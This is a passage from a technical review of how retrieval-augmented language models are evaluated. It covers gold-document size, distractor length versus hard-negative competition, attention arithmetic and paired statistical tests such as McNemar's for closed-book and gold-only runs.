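Larger gold documents also take up a larger share of the prompt. Among 20,000 tokens of distractors, a gold document of 100 tokens makes up 0.5 percent of the text and one of 2,000 tokens makes up 9 percent. Bianchi and colleagues kept the amount of distractor text fixed, so the gold share varied with document size, and they list this as a limitation. Their explanation is partly about share, since they propose that a higher density of relevant text attracts the model's attention.

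Gemini was also tested on the mathematics questions with 5, 10 and 15 distractors, or about 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 tokens. The performance gap between small and large gold documents persisted at all three levels, so the effect isn't limited to one prompt length. But these tests don't separate a document's size from its share of the prompt, because the large document had the larger share each time. A more useful comparison would put the large document in a longer prompt than the small one, so that both have the same share.

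Larger documents may also repeat the answer. A reasoning transcript can arrive at "5050" several times, and a long passage about the halftime show can name Coldplay in every paragraph. Suppose that a model has the same independent chance *q* of noticing each mention. Its chance of noticing at least one of *r* mentions is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

Gemini answered 48 percent of the biomedical questions correctly with small documents. If those documents mention the answer once, a second mention would raise its score to 1 − 0.52² = 73 percent, which matches its score with large documents. By the same formula, Llama 405B would need about two mentions to go from 74 to 92 percent, and GPT-4o would need between two and three to go from 77 to 98 percent.

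The match for Gemini is a coincidence. Mentions in the same document are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that overlooks the document will miss them all. But the calculation shows that even a little repetition could produce an effect of this size.

Bianchi and colleagues addressed these objections when they expanded the study to eleven models and more than 150,000 runs. They report that gold size still predicted success after they controlled for position, repetition of the answer, the ratio of gold to distractor text, the amount of distractor text and the subject area. This makes it less likely that repetition or the gold document's share of the text explains the whole effect. The controls can't fully separate size from share, though, because the ratio and the amount of distractor text together determine the gold document's size. With 20,000 tokens of distractors and a ratio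 of 1 to 20, for example, the gold document must have 1,000 tokens. The controls therefore have to rely on separate comparisons or on statistical assumptions about how the effects combine.

### Instructions to abstain

All three prompts that Bianchi and colleagues print instruct the model to use only the supplied documents and to say so when it doesn't know the answer. In a closed-book or distractor-only run, this wording can stop the model from giving answers it learned in training.

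Bianchi and colleagues say they used the same prompt for every model on a given benchmark, and they print no separate closed-book version. Their code repository, NIH-CARD's *Hidden in the Haystack*, has instructions for preparing the data and rerunning the experiments, but these don't include a closed-book prompt either. The low closed-book scores may therefore reflect models following the prompt's instructions as well as not knowing the answers.

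In the closed-book run on mathematics, models were instructed to write only the final answer, and each response was limited to 256 tokens. A model that could solve a problem with a page of working would often fail under these conditions. A low closed-book score therefore shows that the model couldn't give the answer immediately, which is enough for a control but is weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

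Answering from memory does not explain the effect of gold size, because a model's memory is the same whether the gold document is small or large. If the model sometimes answered from memory in the full run, this would have raised its scores with both sizes and probably narrowed the gap between them.

The instruction to abstain could also affect the full run. A model might find the answer in a single sentence but treat it as weak evidence and abstain. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four newer models with prompts that told them not to make things up, and found that such instructions could stop models from reporting facts that were in the text. This effect can't easily explain Gemini's results, because the same short document was enough when it came first, but it may account for some of the losses in other models.

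The biomedical grades could help settle this because they separate abstentions, which got −1 point, from wrong answers, which got more, usually 0 or 1. But the reported scores count only the answers that passed, so they don't separate models that said they didn't know from models that took an answer from a distractor. Both kinds of model may have failed to find the gold document, but only a model that answered from a distractor would give a user false information.

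### Do newer models still have this problem?

The seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer. The expanded study included some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But nobody outside the original group appears to have published a replication that varies the size of the gold document on newer models.

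Some evidence suggests that the effect of position has weakened. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the model that lost 61 points. The model answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the relevant document was, even when the prompt nearly filled its context window. If a model reliably finds small documents at every position, making them larger can improve its accuracy only slightly.

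This doesn't show that the size of the gold document no longer matters, because the experiment didn't vary it and used only simple questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 61-point drop occurred on specialist questions, with distractors that a search system had chosen for each question. A model may easily find an isolated fact and still overlook one sentence about a gene among dozens of pages about similar genes.

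Ebrahimzadeh and Salili give another reason for caution. They varied how the relevant facts were distributed through a long text and found that accuracy could fall considerably when the facts were spread out. The models they tested included Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scattered facts resemble a set of very small gold documents, but the model also has to combine them, so this isn't a direct test of gold document size.

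Repeating the original experiment would be fairly easy for two of the three datasets. NIH-CARD's repository includes instructions for rebuilding the Natural Questions and mathematics sets from public data. The biomedical set, which produced the clearest published results, depends on retrieved documents that the group can't redistribute because of licensing. Other researchers would have to collect their own distractors, and their scores might differ for that reason alone.

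### An experiment that would isolate size

One way to separate the gold document's size from its share of the text is to lengthen the distractors in proportion to it. In this design, the gold document always makes up 5 percent of the text and contains the answer once.

| Gold document (tokens) | Distractors (tokens) | Total (tokens) | Gold share | Mentions of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% | 1 |
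| 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 | 5% | 1 |
| 1,600 | 30,400 | 32,000 | 5% | 1 |

If accuracy rises down the table, a larger gold document must help, because the prompts also get longer and longer prompts are usually harder. If accuracy stays level or falls, the result is ambiguous, since the extra length may have cancelled a real benefit of size. When the gold document's share of the prompt is fixed, a larger gold document always means a longer prompt, so this ambiguity is unavoidable.

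A second experiment could avoid the problem by keeping every word of the prompt and changing only how the text is divided into documents. It would start with a passage of 1,000 tokens that gives the answer once, in a stretch of 50 tokens that makes sense by itself. There would be three versions of each prompt, all with the same 20,000 tokens of distractors:

- **Whole:** the passage is one document of 1,000 tokens.
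- **Split:** the 50 tokens with the answer are a document of their own, and the other 950 are a separate document elsewhere in the prompt.
- **Transplanted:** the 50 tokens are inside an unrelated distractor of 950 tokens, and the other 950 tokens of the passage are again a separate document elsewhere.

For the Super Bowl question, the sentence naming Coldplay would appear in an article about the show, by itself, or in the middle of an article about something else. The amount of relevant text, the total length and the number of mentions would be the same in all three cases.

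If length alone makes a document easier to find, the transplanted version should score higher than the split one. If related text around the answer helps, the whole version should score higher than the transplanted one. If only the amount of relevant text in the prompt matters, all three should score about the same. A sentence about Coldplay might also stand out in an unrelated article, so trying several host documents would be worthwhile.

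The answer should have the same number of tokens before it in every version. Bianchi and colleagues varied the position of the gold document, but an answer at the end of a large document comes later in the prompt than one in a small document at the same position. The question should appear both before and after the documents, so that the answer's distance from the question matters less.

To test the effect of repetition separately, the experimenter could keep the whole version at 1,000 tokens and replace phrases such as "the band" with "Coldplay", so that the answer appears one, two or four times. If accuracy rises with the number of mentions, repetition probably contributed to the original result.

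The experiment would still need the usual controls. The gold-only run should include all the relevant text in each of its three arrangements, to check that the 50 tokens remain understandable when separated from the rest. The distractor-only run should leave out those 50 tokens but keep the other 950, in case they reveal the answer. The closed-book run needs a prompt that allows answers from memory, and every run should count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

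The experiment would need more than 250 questions to detect a modest effect. If two versions produced different results on 20 percent of questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 5.5 points with 250 questions and 2.8 points with 1,000. With 1,000 questions, the experiment could detect an effect much smaller than the 25-point gap between Gemini's scores with small and large biomedical documents.

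## Is the damage done by length or by content?

Adding distractors makes a prompt longer and also adds text that competes with the gold document for the model's attention. Suppose a model answers "Coldplay" when it has only the gold passage about the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, but "Katy Perry" when the prompt also has twenty passages about other years' shows. Comparing the two runs can't show whether the added length or the competing text caused the error.

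If length does the damage, removing any unneeded text from a RAG system's context should help. If the damage comes from competition by a few documents that look like answers, removing other text is a waste of effort, and the system's builder has to keep those documents out.

Researchers separate the effects of length and content by replacing hard negatives with unrelated documents of the same length, padding the prompt with neutral text, or shortening the prompt while keeping the evidence.

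### Random and related documents

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave four small models 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with its gold passage and up to 18 others. The other passages were either the search system's best matches that lacked the answer or random passages from Wikipedia. Both kinds were about 100 words long, so prompts with the same number of passages were similar in length. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 2 answered correctly. Its closed-book score was 11.2 percent.

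| Position of the gold passage | Gold passage alone | With 18 related passages | With 18 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, next to the question | 56.4 | 37.8 | 55.9 |
| First, far from the question | 56.4 | 23.5 | 34.7 |

Related passages did more damage than random ones at both positions, as the distracting effect would suggest. Random passages barely lowered the score when they came before the gold passage, but lowered it by 22 points when they came between the gold passage and the question.

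The paper became known for the stranger result that random passages sometimes raised accuracy. The accuracy of one model, MPT, rose from 21.5 percent with the gold passage alone to 29.1 percent with eight random passages before it. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced the benefit but found that it did not persist with prompts, models and decoding settings closer to current practice. It attributes the original result to an interaction between the prompt's wording, the limits on the model's output and the scoring. MPT's low starting score fits this explanation. The model only had to copy a few words from a single passage, so a score of 21.5 percent suggests that it had trouble with the required format as much as with reading.

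Such quirks are less likely to explain the gap between related and random passages, because both appeared in the same format. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) also found that the type of distractor matters. When the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose, so having many documents isn't harmful in itself.

### Hard negatives and random documents of equal length

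Luo and colleagues built *MUDDLE* to compare the two kinds of distractor using whole documents. Its 270 questions cover 85 PDFs, many of them long. Each model got every question with the source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, and with two or four random documents added. The random documents were hard negatives for other questions, so both kinds came from the same searches and had the same range of lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

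| Model | Source alone | 2 hard negatives | 2 random | 4 hard negatives | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

For GPT-5-mini, competing content seems to do more damage than length. Four random documents roughly tripled the length of the prompt and lowered the score by 1.5 points, while four hard negatives lowered it by 5.6. The difference between hard negatives and random documents was significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four distractors (p = 0.016).

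Prompts with four hard negatives had about 6 percent more characters than prompts with four random documents, and with two distractors the difference was 11 percent. This extra length probably explains little of the gap. Going from two to four random documents added about 110,000 characters and lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the roughly 20,000 extra characters in the prompts with four hard negatives would lower the score by less than half a point, compared with a gap of 4.1 points.

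The results from the other two models are a better reason for doubt. Gemini did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four random documents, and Grok did slightly better with two hard negatives than with two random documents. Averaged over the three models, hard negatives lowered scores by 1.1 points more than random documents did with two distractors, and by 1.7 points more with four. Luo and colleagues based their main claim on GPT-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions. Choosing a model that way makes a chance result more likely, and a p-value of 0.016 would barely remain significant after a correction for testing three models. They also ran each condition only once, and they describe the effect as "directional rather than precise".

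Small models given short passages lose much more. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Phi-2's answers exactly matched the reference on 52.5 percent of questions when it was given only a 50-word gold snippet, and on 24.5 percent when 19 hard negatives were added. The researchers then replaced 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the search results, keeping the number of passages the same and the total length nearly the same. The score rose to 30.5 percent, recovering only 6 of the 28 lost points.

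Length may not have caused the other 22, because four hard negatives were still in the prompt and a few may cause most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested this by varying the share of hard negatives in prompts of fixed length. If every hard negative did equal harm, the first 10 percent would cause 10 percent of the total fall in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, using 128,000-token prompts with the rest of each prompt filled by a repeated sentence, the first 10 percent caused 58 percent of the fall. Most other combinations of model and dataset showed a similar pattern.

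### Replacing the gold pages

A distractor-only run usually has less text than the full run, so length can affect that comparison too. Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Found But Not Read*, avoided this by always giving the model 16 pages. They replaced each gold page they withdrew with a page that the search system had ranked below the top 16.

Xia and colleagues investigated why their model, Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads pages as images, answered more questions correctly when the prompt also contained text extracted from the same pages. For questions with evidence on one page, the extracted text raised accuracy by 14.9 points when the gold page was present and by 4.3 points when it was missing. For questions that needed two pages, the gain was 12.5 points with both gold pages, 6.6 with one and 3.0 with neither. Roughly three quarters of the benefit therefore depended on the gold pages. The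 number of pages can't explain the difference because it never changed.

Answer leaks accounted for part of the remaining gain. Even without the gold pages, the extracted text contained the answer for 12.4 percent of the one-page questions and 4.8 percent of the two-page questions. After Xia and colleagues excluded these questions, a gain of 2.8 points remained for both types. When they substituted text from a different document, in the same format and under the same size limit, the gain disappeared. The model had apparently used other content from the right document, perhaps as partial clues.

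The text from the wrong document also did no detectable harm when the gold pages were present. But it added at most 4,800 characters, so this result is weak evidence about long prompts.

### Does neutral text do any harm?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that length does harm even when no other content competes with the evidence. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, and put padding between the evidence and the question. The padding was essays in one experiment and blank spaces in another. In a third, they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The masked tokens still counted as positions, so the evidence and the question were up to 30,000 positions apart.

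With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost between 19.6 and 50 points on the four tasks, and Mistral-7B lost between 7.9 and 34. Since no visible text separated the evidence from the question, Du and colleagues concluded that length alone caused the losses. Visible blank spaces did less harm to larger models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2.

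In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) replicated the masking result but disputed what it means. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, two models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu then tested masking on a simple retrieval task, where each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. A control left the same padding visible. With 32,000 tokens of padding, masking lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while visible neutral text barely lowered it.

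The visible and masked prompts were the same length, so length can't explain the difference in their results. Liu attributes it to the long gaps that masking creates between positions, which a model never encounters in training.

This weakens the evidence from the masking experiment, but Du and colleagues have other evidence. The 24.2 percent drop in Llama's accuracy on exam problems came from unmasked essays unrelated to the problems. The results may disagree partly because copying a four-digit code is easier than solving a problem.

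Liu tried visible padding on MMLU, but only up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent with no padding, 57.5 percent with neutral text, 53.9 percent with masked text and 36.0 percent with visible blank spaces. Blank spaces are therefore not neutral padding, at least for this model. Liu's results do not show how much long neutral text harms reasoning.

The problem's position also matters. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among about 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions. When the target problem came last, all nine models scored between 90 and 100 percent, so a long prompt did little harm even though its content was similar. When the target was in the middle, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94 percent to 0 and MiMo-v2-Flash from 96 to 8, but five of the nine models changed by 6 points or less.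 In the first five models tested, 76 percent of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. This suggests that the surrounding problems compete with the target, and that the effect depends on both position and model.

### How a few rivals can outweigh thousands of tokens

The way models calculate attention helps explain these results. While producing an answer, a model gives every earlier token a raw score and turns the scores into shares of attention. It uses softmax, the same calculation that turns raw scores into probabilities for the next token. If we treat the evidence as a single token, its share is

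a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the s_j are the scores of all the other tokens.

Suppose the evidence scores 10, each neutral token scores 0, and each rival token scores 9.5. Their attention weights are then proportional to e¹⁰ (about 22,026), e⁰ (1) and e⁹·⁵ (about 13,360), so one rival token takes as much attention as about 13,360 neutral tokens.

| Other tokens in the prompt | Calculation | Attention on the evidence |
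|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral | 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000) | 96% |
| 30,000 neutral | 22,026 / (22,026 + 30,000) | 42% |
| 1,000 neutral and 1 rival | 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000 + 13,360) | 61% |
| 1,000 neutral and 5 rivals | 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000 + 66,800) | 25% |

Length does damage in this example, since 30,000 neutral tokens take more than half of the attention. The amount of damage depends on how far the evidence outscores the neutral tokens. If those 30,000 tokens scored −2 instead of 0, the evidence would keep 84 percent of the attention. If they scored 0 and the evidence scored only 8, it would keep 9 percent.

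This may be why some other experiments found more harm from irrelevant text. Liu's question repeats the wording of the evidence almost exactly, which should give the evidence a high score. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, found that adding irrelevant text reduced accuracy faster when the question and the evidence were less similar.

Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the small set of Llama-3.1-8B's components that attend most to the gold passage. Hard negatives scored 2 to 3 below the gold passage, and filler about 7 to 10 below. The average difference between hard negatives and filler was 5.83, so one token of a hard negative competes with the gold passage as much as e⁵·⁸³, or about 340, tokens of filler. Replacing 10 percent of the filler with hard negatives therefore multiplies the total competition by about 35 (0.9 + 0.1 × 340 = 34.9), while replacing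 the rest multiplies it by only about another 10. This fits their finding that the first few hard negatives cause most of the damage.

Liu compared attention with errors across 126,473 trials. Attention on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much the correct answer's probability fell, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8 percent. These are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed.

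The competing sentences in Liu's task also differ from most hard negatives because many of them give the river a different code, and a reader can't tell from the prompt which code is correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens full of competing sentences, but an average 32,000-token prompt contained about 50 sentences that gave the river a different code.

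A passage about the 2015 halftime show is more like a sentence that gives the code of something other than the river, because it has the same form but a different subject. Such sentences had almost no effect on accuracy. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent when no sentence contradicted the evidence and 25 to 52 percent when at least one did. Liu couldn't make this comparison for longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contradictions reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence about ordinary hard negatives.

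The retrieval results come from one synthetic task and five models with at most 3 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B was given neutral text of up to 32,000 tokens, and OLMo-2-1B's score fell to 91 percent with just 2,048 tokens of it. A 7-billion-parameter model was used only in the MMLU replication.

### Shortening the prompt

If length is harmful, shortening the prompt should restore accuracy, as long as the evidence stays in. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared two ways of cutting prompts to a quarter of their length. One removed the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained, and the other kept all the text that might be needed. The table gives percent accuracy on BABILong before and after cutting. BABILong is a test that scatters simple facts about people and objects through the prose of old books.

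| Model | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 → 5.8 | 19.6 → 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 → 15.8 | 32.5 → 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 → 28.3 | 72.5 → 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 → 30.8 | 93.3 → 95.0 |

Removing the middle of the prompts lowered accuracy mostly by removing evidence, since fewer than 1 percent of the shortened prompts still contained all the facts. This test alone therefore doesn't show that shorter prompts make models worse.

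Removing only filler is a better test of length. It raised Haiku's score by 8 points and Sonnet's by 10, but made little difference to Opus and GPT-5.5. Arjmandi argues that those two were already at their ceiling. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, but Opus still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so filler probably didn't cause most of its errors. These averages may understate the harm filler does, because a quarter of the samples had no filler to remove.

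Gao and colleagues shortened prompts that contained hard negatives, and competition doesn't easily explain their results. The prompts started at about 131,000 tokens. In one test, 80 percent of the distractor text was hard negatives and 20 percent was random Wikipedia passages, and they gradually removed hard negatives. In the other, they reversed the proportions and removed random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard negatives improved accuracy more only at 27,000 tokens, when almost no hard negatives were left in the first test.

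When Gao and colleagues removed random passages, the amount of hard-negative text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. If those hard negatives were already taking most of the attention, removing random text should have changed little. Either length itself does some harm, or random passages compete for attention much more strongly than the repeated filler sentence behind the figure of 340. Gao and colleagues also shortened prompts while keeping the share of hard negatives constant, but that test can't separate the two explanations because it removed hard negatives along with everything else. Measuring the scores of random passages, as they did for the filler, would help to decide between them.

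## What do differences between the runs prove?

Most of the comparisons so far subtract one average score from another. In the SeedRG study, for example, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 50.0 percent of the original HotpotQA questions correctly closed-book and 83.8 percent with only the gold documents, a context gain of 33.8 points. These averages don't show which questions GPT-5 got right in each run, so they don't establish that 33.8 percent of the answers came from the documents or that the other 50 percent came from memory.

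### Gained and lost questions

Each question has one of four results:

| | Right with the gold document | Wrong with the gold document |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | Kept | Lost |
| Wrong closed-book | Gained | Missed both times |

The context gain is the share of questions gained minus the share lost, because kept questions add equally to both scores. A context gain of 33.8 points could mean that 33.8 percent of questions were gained and none lost, or that 40 percent were gained and 6.2 percent lost.

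The two averages do limit the possibilities. Liu and colleagues used 74 questions, so GPT-5 got 37 right closed-book and 62 right with the gold documents. If *k* is the number of kept questions, the bounds follow in four steps:

1. GPT-5 lost 37 − *k* questions and gained 62 − *k*.
2. It can't have kept more than the 37 questions it got right closed-book. If *k* is 37, it lost none and gained 25.
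3. It got 12 questions wrong with the gold documents (74 − 62), so it can't have lost more than 12. If it lost 12, *k* is 25 and it gained 37.
4. The share gained is therefore between 25/74 and 37/74, or 33.8 and 50.0 percent. The share lost is between 0 and 12/74, or 16.2 percent.

| | Kept | Gained | Lost | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest losses | 37 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| Most losses | 25 | 37 | 12 | 0 |

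If closed-book accuracy is C and gold-only accuracy is G, the share lost is at least max(0, C − G) and at most min(C, 1 − G). The share gained is the share lost plus G − C.

The two extremes call for different fixes. If losses are as few as possible, the documents never turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the remaining errors are questions that GPT-5 gets wrong with or without them. If losses are as many as possible, GPT-5 gets every question right in at least one of the two runs, but the documents cause it to miss about a third of the questions it can answer without them. In that case, a system that could tell when to ignore the documents would score 100 percent.

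Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, reports enough detail to fill in the whole table. The test had 300 questions with three options each, from Polish entrance examinations for legal trainees. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 278 right closed-book and 289 right with articles of law that a search system had found. (These are retrieved documents instead of gold ones, but the table works the same way.)

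| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 268 | 10 |
| Wrong closed-book | 21 | 1 |

The full table suggests that the model relies on the retrieved articles to choose an option, although Cengiz infers from the averages that it doesn't, since it does almost as well without them. With retrieval, the model correctly answered 21 of the 22 questions it had missed closed-book (95 percent) and 268 of the 278 it had got right (96 percent). A model that ignored the articles should have had trouble again with the questions it had missed.

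The 22 misses could also have been random slips that almost any second attempt would have fixed. A second closed-book run would show how many the model can fix without documents.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Two runs of the same test rarely give identical results. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, repeated a set of benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B with the same command, and the answers to 1.3 percent of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When they changed only the hardware or the software that ran the model, up to 2.8 percent changed. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave a compressed version of the same model 147 pairs of identical prompts. The two answers matched word for word in 88.4 percent of the pairs, and only one pair differed in correctness.

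In Cengiz's test, the answers to 31 of the 300 questions changed, or 10 percent. That is well above these rates, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the changes. The comparison is rough, because Cengiz used a different model and any change to a prompt can alter some answers, whether or not the model uses the added text.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would produce. It ignores the kept questions and those missed both times. If the documents made no difference to accuracy, each question that changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. For *b* gains and *c* losses, the original test statistic is

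(b − c)² / (b + c)

and larger values are less likely to be chance. With few changed questions, Kübler and colleagues recommend calculating the coin-toss probability exactly.

Cengiz's 21 gains and 10 losses give a p-value of 0.072, meaning that if gains and losses were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100. That figure includes a standard correction for small samples. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. The result shouldn't be judged by that threshold, since whether it passes depends on the correction.

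McNemar's test also checks only whether accuracy differs between the two runs, which is narrower than whether the model used the documents. If retrieval corrected 20 wrong answers and made 20 right answers wrong, the p-value would be 1, although 40 results had changed. A high p-value is therefore no evidence that the model ignored its documents.

Paired results are best, but the averages sometimes bound the gains and losses tightly enough to run the test. For GPT-5's context gain on HotpotQA, the least favourable possibility is 37 gains and 12 losses. That still gives a p-value of about 0.0005, so the gold documents clearly raised its accuracy.

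In the same study, GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent on the SeedRG version of HotpotQA with the gold documents and 47.3 percent with documents from HippoRAG, a retrieval system that indexes its collection as a graph of facts. The difference is only three questions, 35 against 32, too few to show that HippoRAG's documents were better. The p-value would be lowest if GPT-5 gained three correct answers with HippoRAG's documents and lost none. It would then be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, the probability that three coin flips all land the same way. Every other combination of gains and losses with the same totals gives a higher p-value, so no paired analysis could make the difference significant.

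The study's other results don't show a consistent advantage either. Across three models and the original and SeedRG versions of three datasets, HippoRAG was ahead of the gold documents in eight comparisons, behind in seven and level in three. Cengiz's retrieval system also led to more correct answers than the gold articles, 289 against 283, but chance could explain that difference too (p = 0.29). Fourteen questions were answered correctly only with the retrieval system and eight only with the gold articles. The system supplied up to ten articles instead of one, which may have helped, and for 36 questions the collection had no identifiable gold article.

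### Margins of error with 74 questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the margin of error from the differences on individual questions. For *n* questions with right-or-wrong scores, the 95 percent margin on the context gain is approximately

1.96 × √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n]

For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, this gives a margin of 11 points if there were no losses and 17 points if there were 12. The unpublished cells therefore affect both the precision and the meaning of the context gain. Treating the two scores as independent gives 14 points. Pairing usually narrows the margin, because a question that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other, but documents that correct many answers and spoil many others can widen it.

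Such formulas assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The problem is worse when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. GPT-5 got one of the 74 SeedRG questions right closed-book, or 1.4 percent, and the usual formula gives an interval from −1.3 to 4.0 percent. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.2 to 7.3 percent, so the true accuracy could be several times the published figure.

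Asking each question several times reduces only one of the two sources of variance that Miller identifies in a score. With *K* answers per question, the variance from the model giving different answers to the same question shrinks to 1/*K* of its size, while the variance from the choice of questions stays the same. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across the questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

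Averaging repeated answers and pairing the comparison can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, but only by 2 to 4 points in a typical paired comparison with averaged answers (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

Repeating the runs also makes the results for individual questions more informative. If a model answers a question correctly in none of ten closed-book attempts but in all ten attempts with the gold document, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If it goes from four correct answers to six, the document may have had no effect. With only one attempt per run, both questions could be counted as gained.

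However, collecting a hundred answers to each of the 74 questions can only give a precise measurement of the document's effect on this benchmark. Another 74 questions might have given a different context gain.

### Two models with the same scores

Even with a complete table of results and enough repeated runs that chance no longer matters, an experimenter may be unable to tell whether a model uses its documents.

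Two hypothetical models are tested on 100 questions, and both learned the same 50 answers in training. The first reads every document and uses its memory only if it finds no answer there. The second reads the documents only when it can't recall the answer. Both misread the gold documents for 16 of the 50 unfamiliar questions, and for 8 more when distractors are present. Neither takes a wrong answer from a distractor.

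| Run | First model: reads first | Second model: recalls first | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 50 recalled | 50 recalled | 50% |
| Distractor-only | 50 recalled, after finding no answer in the documents | 50 recalled | 50% |
| Gold-only | 84 read | 50 recalled, 34 read | 84% |
| Full | 76 read | 50 recalled, 26 read | 76% |

The two models have the same score in each of the four runs and the same result on every question. Both answer 50 questions correctly in both the closed-book and gold-only runs, 34 only in the gold-only run, none only in the closed-book run, and 16 in neither. If one of the familiar questions is about Super Bowl 50, both models answer "Coldplay" every time. Yet in the gold-only run, the first model takes all 84 of its correct answers from the documents, while the second takes only 34 from them. An experimenter would have to change what the documents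 say to tell the two models apart.

The models differ only in the kept questions, which a model answers correctly both with and without the document. For these questions, the controls can't show whether the model used the document, however many times the experimenter repeats them. For GPT-5 on the original HotpotQA, kept questions account for 25 to 37 of its 62 correct answers with the gold documents, or 40 to 60 percent. For Cengiz's model with retrieval, they account for 268 of 289, or 93 percent. This share will tend to grow as benchmarks age.

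It is equally hard to tell from the scores whether a model used the document on questions it missed both with and without it. The model may have ignored the document, or read it and misunderstood it. Comparing the wrong answers can help. If the model answers "Maroon 5" closed-book but "Beyoncé" with a gold document that lists her as a guest, it probably used the document.

Gained questions are the most informative because, unless the model got them right by chance, it needed something in the prompt to answer them. Lost questions are also evidence that the added text had an effect, though a harmful one.

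The invented models behave more neatly than real ones would. A real model that reads first would misread some documents about facts it already knew, and so get wrong some questions it had answered correctly without the documents, whereas a model that always recalled what it could would not. If there are more of these errors than chance would produce, that is evidence against pure recall. But an absence of them doesn't show that a model is recalling, because a careful reader might not make any either.

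A distractor-only run can sometimes distinguish the two strategies as well, if the prompt forbids answers from memory. Fasolino gave a small Llama model three irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered correctly in 83.7 percent of the closed-book runs. A model that answered from memory whenever it could would not have abstained every time.

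Fasolino concludes that the context replaces the model's knowledge instead of competing with it. The run with only irrelevant passages doesn't prove this, since a model might abstain when passages are obviously off-topic but still answer from memory when they look useful. The run with ordinary retrieval gives the conclusion some support. Accuracy was 77.6 percent, lower than closed-book, and the model no longer correctly answered eight questions for which the search had missed the answer. For example, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages. The test had only 37 different questions, and the closed-book run necessarily used a different instruction.

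### When a clue needs two parts of the input

A gained question shows that the prompt helped, but the model may have used something other than the statement that supports the answer. Partial-input baselines, the hypothesis-only and question-only tests that preceded RAG, had the same problem. The reasoning about what such a test can prove still applies, although the classifiers used in them are long out of date.

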